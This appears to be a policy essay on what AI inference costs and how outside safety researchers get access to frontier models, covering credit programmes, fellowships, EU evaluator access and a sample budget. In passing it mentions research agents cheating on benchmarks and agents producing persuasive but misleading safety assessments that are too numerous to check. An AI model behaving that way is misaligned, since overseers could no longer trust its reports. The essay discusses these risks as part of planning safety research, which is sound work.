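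*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes a version of this argument about the whole field. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that alignment research is limited only by the ability of AI models and will therefore speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers matter more and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

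If that is right, a funder can't wait until the critical period to buy billions of dollars of agent time, because the groups that will use the agents have to hire and organise beforehand. The claim is probably too strong for well-measured problems, where five agents and a scoring program have already produced good methods with little supervision. It's more convincing for problems that nobody yet knows how to score.

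#### Experiments

Some researchers expect labs to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference once agents do most of the work. Inference would then be at most a sixth of the combined bill, and a tenfold fall in the price of inference would cut that bill by no more than 15%.

The evidence for this is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reached a similar conclusion about two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after the companies went public. But both sources compare experiments with final training. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on inference for research, and they ask labs to publish it.

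In safety research, whether cheaper inference narrows or widens the gap depends on the size of the model under study. In Chen and colleagues' study, with chips at $4 an hour, the agents cost about as much as the chips when each agent retrained a small model on a single chip. When the agents retrained a model with 72 billion parameters, the chips cost about eight times as much as the agents.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when it can't. The baseline model suggested that research labour and compute replace each other easily. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the need to run experiments at the scale of the newest AI models, the estimate dropped to about zero. In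 that case, extra researchers, human or automated, would achieve little without extra chips.

Cunningham and colleagues had limited data and call their findings inconclusive. Still, the contrast suggests that cheap tokens will help outside groups that test ideas on small models, because they can use agents to plan better and run fewer experiments. More reasoning won't tell a group whether a method works at frontier scale.

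#### Human review

Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. The cost of checking depends on r, the share of methods that a person reviews:

cost per method = inference + r × cost of one review

Inference cost about $6 per method. If a researcher earning $150 an hour spent an hour reviewing each method, the total would be $156 per method, and a tenfold fall in token prices would save only 3%. If the researcher reviewed only the best 5 of 160 methods, the average cost would fall to $10.69 per method, and the same price fall would save about half. Cheaper tokens are therefore worth much more to a group that can trust an automatic score to choose which results to review.

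The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, explains when that trust is reasonable. Tasks where the goal is to raise a measurable score are the easiest to evaluate. Empirical alignment research is harder, but it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

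*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents could produce a persuasive but badly misleading safety assessment without intending to deceive, because much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success. More tokens could make this worse by letting agents produce too much plausible work for anyone to check.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, pointing out that people don't have to approve every step. Research could continue while they evaluate it, and they could intervene only when they find a problem. He would also use large amounts of automated empirical research to develop better ways of evaluating the rest of the research. That seems a sensible use of cheap inference, but it leaves the field dependent on scarce experts for some time. Carlsmith lists the shortage of examples and of people who can give feedback among the ways automation could fail.

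Review capacity limits both labs and outside groups, but the limit favours whichever has more experienced reviewers per project, which will often be a lab. An outside group can partly avoid it by choosing problems with reliable scores, where its token budget also achieves the most.

### The forecast gap in uplift

The usefulness ratio, U₁ / U₂, could come to matter more than budgets. If Uplift(T) is how much the best model at time T speeds up research, and outsiders get each model after a delay of δ, then:

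gap = Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ)

When uplift grows exponentially, a fixed delay produces a constant gap. If uplift doubles every six months, a three-month delay always leaves outsiders 1.4 times slower, and a six-month delay leaves them 2 times slower. The gap grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Nardo assumed that it will shrink, and took figures from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The figures below date from mid-2026. Nardo gave the uplift that lab staff and outsiders would each have, and the gap is the ratio of the two.

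| Date and milestone | Lab staff | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Gap | Outsiders, 6 months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, top-expert AI | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that a company building it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

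In June 2028 a three-month delay would be an inconvenience, but by February 2029 it would put outsiders behind by a factor of 9, the same ratio as $180 to $20 a day in the earlier example. A group relying on open-weight models would be closer to the six-month column and could be behind by a factor of 25. A price cut wouldn't help much unless outsiders could match a better model by using more tokens from an older one.

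These numbers should be treated with a lot of caution because they require uplift to rise from 9 to 84 between November 2028 and February 2029, doubling about every four weeks. Nothing like that has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, although they think the figure has been rising.

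The dates are also uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Model for relying on time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Changing one parameter, which controls how fast time horizons accelerate, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Later versions of the model give more weight to measured gains in coding speed, which partly answers the criticism.

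Nardo also warned that the table probably overestimates the gap, because it covers software research and outsiders will focus on work that AI speeds up less. Suppose AI gives no speed-up on a tenth of each group's work, such as interviewing policymakers or agreeing on what a benchmark should measure. A group with an uplift of 84 on the rest then works 9 times faster overall, and a group with an uplift of 9 works 5 times faster, so the gap falls from 9 to 1.8. If AI gives no speed-up on half of the work, the gap is 1.1.

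Nardo suggests that giving outsiders the same models as lab staff might be better than multiplying their headcount by ten. If the gap is ninefold, the two would be worth roughly the same, and equal access would surely be cheaper. If the gap is only 1.8-fold, the larger headcount would be worth far more. The case for equal access is strongest for groups that spend nearly all their time writing code and running experiments, and weakest for those working on policy.

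### Whether outsiders can simply buy what they need

Researchers disagree about how much this will matter in practice. Optimists argue that several companies have strong models and plenty of compute, and outside groups need only one of them to keep selling access. They also argue that building a model and using it well take different skills, so labs have a reason to sell to specialists instead of doing everything themselves. On this view, outside groups should focus on learning to use agents and building the software around them.

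Sceptics reply that compute will determine the gap. Once agents can do most AI research, labs may use more of their chips for their own work than for customers, and outside groups that buy tokens won't be able to compete. Labs may also stop selling their best models, because the models are too useful for cyberattacks or because labs can earn more by using them to run businesses.

Nardo leans towards the sceptics and thinks it more likely than not that labs won't sell superhuman AI researchers to the public before reaching superintelligence. If so, outsiders would fall further behind each month rather than staying three or six months behind.

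Events in 2026 partly supported each side. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models and cut some prices, as the optimists would expect, but in April Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Competition is also a weaker guarantee of access when governments can withdraw models, because an export order could affect every American lab at once.

The compute figures are mixed as well. Epoch AI estimates that the top labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, so outsiders can still rent chips elsewhere to run open-weight models. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, a lab with 10% of the world's compute would have 24% three years later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its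 2025 budget. SpaceX has been renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, so labs are also taking some of the spare compute.

Part of the disagreement is about what outside research is for. Someone who thinks alignment research has to keep pace with labs' work on capabilities will care about relative compute, because finishing sooner doesn't help if dangerous systems also arrive sooner. Someone who wants an independent audit or a better benchmark needs only affordable tokens and a good enough model. The optimists have the better argument about audits and benchmarks, at least while labs keep selling models only a few months old. The sceptics' case looks stronger for research that has to keep pace with capabilities, provided that the important safety experiments need frontier-scale compute. Much theoretical work and many studies of small models don't need compute on that scale.

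### Large and small outside groups

Cheaper inference could also change which outside groups do the research. Small groups benefit most when falling prices bring a project within their budget, and individuals can use flat-rate subscriptions that large institutes may not get.

Large groups can spread their setup costs over more projects. Before agents are useful, someone has to connect them to chips, build scoring programs and add monitors to catch cheating. Suppose this setup costs $60,000 and each project then costs $20,000. A group with $100,000 a year can complete 2 projects and a group with $2 million can complete 97, so the larger group has 20 times the budget but completes about 48 times as many projects.

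If a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the cost of each project to $16,500, the large group completes 117 projects and the small one still completes 2. If prices stay the same but shared open-source tools reduce the setup cost to $10,000, the small group completes 4 projects and the large one 99. In this example, a funder who wants small groups to keep up would do better to pay for shared tools than to subsidise tokens. The code for Petri, Bloom and both of Anthropic's automated-researcher studies is already public, so part of this saving is available now.

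Rich and poor AI companies offer an analogy. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute can push companies to be efficient and to try risky ideas, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers have found important new techniques. A company whose training runs are many times larger loses more when a risky idea fails, so it may stick to familiar methods. But rich companies can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether an idea still works at scale. Similarly, small safety groups can probably take on unusual questions more easily than the labs can, but they probably also have more difficulty proving that their answers hold for frontier models.

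Many small groups might also explore more ideas than one large group running hundreds of copies of the same agent. The evidence on whether such variety helps is mixed. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started in a different direction. Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' methods into families and found no correlation between how evenly the agents spread their attempts among the families and how well they performed. Variety may matter more on open-ended problems than when every agent is trying to raise the same benchmark scores.

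Large groups will probably keep their advantage in reviewing results for longer than their advantage in affording tokens. A group of 20 can have one person check another's benchmarks, and can have someone on staff with experience of how agents cheat. A doctoral student working alone has to spot the cheating without that help, and the number of results to check grows with every price cut.

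## Choosing a route to cheaper or fuller access

Outside groups can get tens of thousands of dollars' worth of free tokens, but the extra tokens don't expand what they're allowed to do with a model. Few routes let a group run a lab's model without safeguards, and routes that provide unreleased models usually do so only for a particular test. In return, the lab may want to approve what the group publishes.

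The table compares the main routes. The last one comes from a European code that most large American labs have signed.

| Route | Money or tokens | Fewer safeguards | Unreleased models | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits | $1,000 to $50,000 | No | No | Small, unless the group comes to rely on them |
| Lab fellowship | About $60,000 of compute over four months at Anthropic | Rarely | Rarely | Lab mentors propose the projects |
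| Testing a model for a lab | Payment or credits | Sometimes | Often, for the test only | The lab may have to approve publications |
| Philanthropic grant | Whatever the funder agrees to | No | No | None towards the lab |
| Evaluator access under the EU code | Free access after release | Yes | For tests before release | The lab can briefly delay publication |

### Free credits

Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers gave them $1,000 in API credits, and sometimes more, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*. Anthropic may have changed the amount since.

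Anthropic made a much larger offer in August 2026. *Expanding support for scientists* opened its AI for Science programme, which had mostly supported biologists, to other fields. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. The full amount would pay for the agents in about 50 runs like the five-agent ones in Chen and colleagues' study. But the announcement doesn't mention AI safety, so a safety group would have to persuade Anthropic that its project qualifies.

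Anthropic also offered one-year Claude subscriptions to 10,000 scientists. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. The head of a research team at a university or nonprofit research institution can apply and then add the rest of the team.

Neither offer relaxes the safeguards. At the time of the announcement, biologists with free credits still had to use Opus models for professional work because Fable blocked their questions. Anthropic's *Credit terms* also prohibit customers from transferring credits, so several small groups can't pool theirs for one large experiment. Promotional credits expire after a year unless Anthropic sets another date.

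OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which last 12 months and work on any of its public models. The full $1,000 would pay for about 23 runs of the 100-step alignment experiment on GPT-6 Astra at September prices. OpenAI's median researcher uses that much inference in less than two days.

OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the review. A group that just misses a review could wait over four months. Academics and research nonprofits can apply, and they can reapply if they need more credits. The normal usage policies still cover safety research, so a researcher whose tests lead to a ban has to appeal through the help centre.

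University researchers have a better option. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free use of the company's frontier models for 10,000 researchers in summer 2026, rising to 100,000 through 2027. Each can invite four collaborators from the same institution. Only selected degree-granting research universities are eligible, which excludes independent nonprofits.

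The Future of Life Institute found no credit programme at Google DeepMind in July 2025. But the company provided many mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and published the weights of its smaller Gemma 3 model.

### Fellowships

A fellowship can supply more compute than most credit programmes. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over the four-month fellowship. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic also paid American fellows $3,850 a week. Fellows mainly use public APIs and open-weight models, so they get money and advice but usually no special permissions. Chen's project was unusual because its last experiment used an early version of Opus 4.8.

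Anthropic expects fellows to publish, and over 65% of the more than 200 people who have taken part have done so. The program limits fellows' independence earlier, when Anthropic's mentors propose the projects. A fellow who wants to study how Anthropic's products harm users, for instance, might not find a mentor.

Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time. A five-person group that sends someone to the fellowship loses a fifth of its staff for four months and might not get that person back. The fellowship probably makes more sense for someone who hasn't yet joined a group.

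In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot that will run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It offers a monthly stipend, API credits and mentors, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Fellows must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset.

### Testing models for a lab

Labs mostly choose which organisations test their models before release. OpenAI once invited any safety researcher to apply, but its *Early access for safety testing* gives 10 January 2025 as the closing date for applications.

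This route can provide the version without safeguards, but it has the strictest publishing terms. The contract excerpts OpenAI has released set no deadline for approving a publication, and trade secrets stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets.

A group with little compute can also review a lab's experiments instead of running its own. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Repeating this would have been very expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. The assessors still had to rely on what OpenAI showed them.

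Groups that do work a lab values could ask for permission, on top of payment, to use the new model on all their projects, including ones the lab didn't commission. That permission could be worth more than credits. But a group that depends on it may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the lab.

### Grants and public compute

A grant from a foundation leaves the group free to criticise any lab, but the group still pays list prices and gets the public version of the model. Funders can sometimes negotiate better terms. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a survey of what labs had shared up to about 2024, reports that Anthropic gave free API access to some grantees of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Labs also make grants themselves, and in 2023 OpenAI set aside $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman AI.

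Researchers can use publicly funded chips to run open-weight models and train small ones, but not to run Claude or GPT-6 unless the lab agrees. OpenAI is working with the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission to bring its models to researchers at national laboratories and universities. An independent nonprofit would probably need a partner at one of those institutions to benefit.

### What the EU Code promises evaluators

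The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list.

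A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the Act but can do so in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Measure 3.5 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models already on sale. For each systemic risk, a lab must give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the model's most capable public version and to that version's chain of thought, if it has one. The lab must also give them access to the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model if the lab has made one. The Code doesn't define "free", but it most naturally means that evaluators don't pay.

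The lab has to publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can set stricter ones for the version without safeguards. It can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It also can't "delay or block publication for more than 30 business days", except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would make the risk materially worse. These rules are much better for evaluators than OpenAI's contract terms, but OpenAI's terms apply to tests before release, which the 30-day limit doesn't clearly cover.

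Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 cover the full risk assessment that a lab must complete before release. Outside evaluators should get "adequate compute budgets", engineering support and, where appropriate, a helpful-only version and access to the model's internals. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. The word "free" doesn't appear in these appendices, but a lab that has to provide the compute budget presumably can't charge for the tokens.

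A lab can skip outside evaluation before release if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Neither set of rules applies in full if the lab can show that a model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. A minor update might qualify, but a new flagship that is much better at hacking probably wouldn't.

How much access a lab must give is still unclear. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They propose three levels. The lowest allows only prompts and outputs, with little background information. The middle level adds limited access to internals, and the highest includes full access to internals and fine-tuning. They think the lowest level could be enough for a minor update.

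Outside testers have also had less time than the Code suggests. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That was before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the next few flagship releases will be better evidence of whether labs follow the suggested timetable.

Evaluators must be independent, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab. The Code requires free access for evaluations, so that access presumably doesn't count as dependence. A group that gets half its annual inference as credits from the lab it evaluates has a weaker claim to independence. The Code sets no threshold, so a group that wants to evaluate Claude might do well to keep Anthropic's credits to a small share of its budget.

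The Code may also influence companies that haven't signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares testing at eight companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with these appendices. A company that compares poorly faces no legal penalty, but governments and customers may notice.

### Whether the Code covers AI as a research worker

The Code was written for people who study a model. Advocates of equal access argue that it also entitles evaluators to use a lab's best model to do research. They reason that an evaluator with 20 business days could test far more with agents as good as the lab's own, so the "adequate" resources in Appendix 3.4 include such agents. The Code's recitals give this argument some support, since they call for interpreting every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

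Appendix 3.4 requires access to "the model", meaning the one under evaluation, to carry out the evaluations in Appendix 3. The glossary defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. Neither passage mentions help with an evaluator's other research, which suggests that the required access doesn't cover it.

The two readings overlap in one case. A group auditing a new Claude model before release might want another copy of that model to act as the auditor. The second copy would be doing research, but it would also be part of the evaluation, so the request seems reasonable under Appendix 3.4. It would be much harder to argue that the Code entitles the same group to use the model to retrain Llama. Until the Commission gives guidance, a group should ask for agents as part of a specific evaluation and expect no more than that.

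### Proposals for equal access

Labs have real reasons to restrict access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, drew on 39 experts and found seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work has finished. Charnock and colleagues note a less obvious leak, which is that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token may be able to work out the model's size. An outsider with a helpful-only model could also use it to carry out a cyberattack.

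Both papers recommend controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and access limited to what the work requires. These controls were designed for evaluations, and a group running agents all day would be harder to monitor. Security isn't the only obstacle. METR and the UK institute already handle unreleased models but may not be free to use them for their other research, and better security would not have got a London group past the nationality rule on Mythos 5.1. A group should probably find out what a lab requires before paying for an expensive security certificate.

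Each lab could publish a policy on who can get which models. At present, a lab employee who wants to help an outside group has to arrange a special exception, which takes time. A published policy would also help a lab that worries about seeming to favour its friends, because it could point to the criteria. The lab might choose criteria that are easy to defend in public but exclude valuable, obscure work, such as philosophy about AI, though critics could at least see those criteria and argue for changing them. Labs could start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain sample with a section on independent external evaluators.

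Small groups might do better if a single organisation negotiated with the labs for them. It would learn each lab's procedures, find the right people to talk to and help its clients meet security requirements. Established groups already have contacts at the labs and might negotiate better themselves, and the organisation would need capable staff who could be doing other useful work. Even so, a new group with no contacts would still need help. Because Anthropic's credits aren't transferable, the organisation would have to get credits issued to each client separately or agree special terms with Anthropic.

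Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed that labs take on "pseudo-employees", who would have internal access but no shares in the company. Bank regulators similarly place staff full-time in banks' offices. Anthropic had already given Greenblatt employee-level access, and METR's access since October is close to this model. The arrangement deals with many security concerns because the outsider can work on the lab's computers under the lab's rules. But it doesn't scale well. If a lab with 5,000 staff limited such posts to 5% of its workforce, outside groups would share 250 places. Pseudo-employees would also probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements and work with only one lab, which may be acceptable for auditors but would suit few university researchers.

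A wealthy funder could instead buy a data centre and rent it to a lab on condition that outside groups get the lab's best models. This would give outsiders bargaining power when labs are short of chips. But a $1 billion data centre is small next to Anthropic's compute spending of almost $40 billion a year. A government order could also prevent the lab from keeping its side of the deal, as happened with Fable in June. The funder could then use the chips for experiments or rent them to someone else, so the money wouldn't be wasted. The bigger problem may be the funder's independence, because earning rent from a lab would give it a financial interest in the lab's growth.

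The most far-reaching proposal, from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would require a lab to offer the public, through an API, any model its employees can use. This would make it harder for a lab to speed up its own research in secret or to gain power that nobody else has. But the public includes criminals and hostile governments, and the newest models can break into well-defended networks without help. A lab could reduce the danger by adding safeguards to the public version, but outside researchers would still lack the version that staff use. Requiring access only for vetted safety groups would avoid much of the danger and seems more achievable, but it would give up much of the public scrutiny Kokotajlo wants.

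A published policy seems the best of these proposals to start with. It requires little from a lab, and outside groups could use it to check whether their access is getting better or worse.

### A $200,000 budget for five people

Suppose an independent nonprofit has five researchers and $200,000 a year for inference, with separate money for salaries and training chips. It studies how to make models safer and audits public models. The budget below treats the 100-step alignment experiment as a typical agent run and uses the prices given earlier.

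| Use | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions for writing code | Five at $200 a month | $12,000 |
| Difficult runs on Claude Fable 5.2 | 3,000 at $11.96 | $35,880 |
| Ordinary runs on Claude Opus 5.5 | 6,000 at $7.96 | $47,760 |
| Petri audits using Opus 5.5 | 20 sets of 905 audits at $2,200 | $44,000 |
| Runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted | 4,000 at $5.76 | $23,040 |
| Grading jobs of similar size on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10,000 at $0.66 | $6,600 |
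| Rented chips for studying Kimi's internals | 120 hours at $96 | $11,520 |
| Reserve for price rises and failed runs | | $19,200 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

About 70% of the money goes to the labs' models and 21% to open-weight ones. A control team that keeps triggering Fable's safeguards should shift more of its spending to Kimi. A group that only retrains small models could drop the Fable runs and save almost $36,000.

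Credits could add a quarter to this budget. If Anthropic granted one project the full $50,000, the credits would cover all the ordinary Opus runs, provided they belonged to that project. This would free $47,760 in cash for things Claude credits can't buy, such as chips or another company's models. OpenAI's $1,000 would add half a percent. The group should plan without either, because both require an application and expire. If it qualified for Anthropic's scientist subscriptions, five premium seats would cost $900 a year, though their limits may be lower than those of the $200 plans.

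#### Volume

The group spends $160 per researcher per working day, compared with more than $600 at list prices for OpenAI's median researcher. If each of the five researchers used a subscription as heavily as Migdal did, the group would get tokens worth about $215,000 at list prices for $12,000. That would raise its usage to roughly $320 per researcher per day at list prices, just over half the OpenAI median. Matching the median at list prices would cost $750,000 a year.

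#### Permissions

The budget doesn't buy a helpful-only Claude, and Fable's classifiers can interrupt any of the 3,000 Fable runs. At the block rates considered earlier, about 90 runs would hit a block if the work were ordinary, or about 1,900 if it were close to a restricted topic. The group could apply for evaluator access under the EU Code, but that would cover its audits of Claude and probably not its other research. The cybersecurity trusted-access programme might help if the group's work counts as defence.

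#### Unreleased models

The group will also start using each new model one to three months after lab staff do, if the lab sells it at all. The group would get earlier access by testing models for a lab, but would have to decide whether that access is worth more than the freedom to publish.

#### Staff time

Before asking for more tokens, the group should work out whether it can check the output of the runs it already pays for. The Fable, Opus and Kimi runs total 13,000 a year, or about ten per researcher per working day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take almost 2,200 hours, more than one person's working year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $325,000, well over the whole inference budget. Unless the group can trust automatic scores to pick out the runs worth reading, it might get more sound research from a sixth researcher than from a larger token budget.
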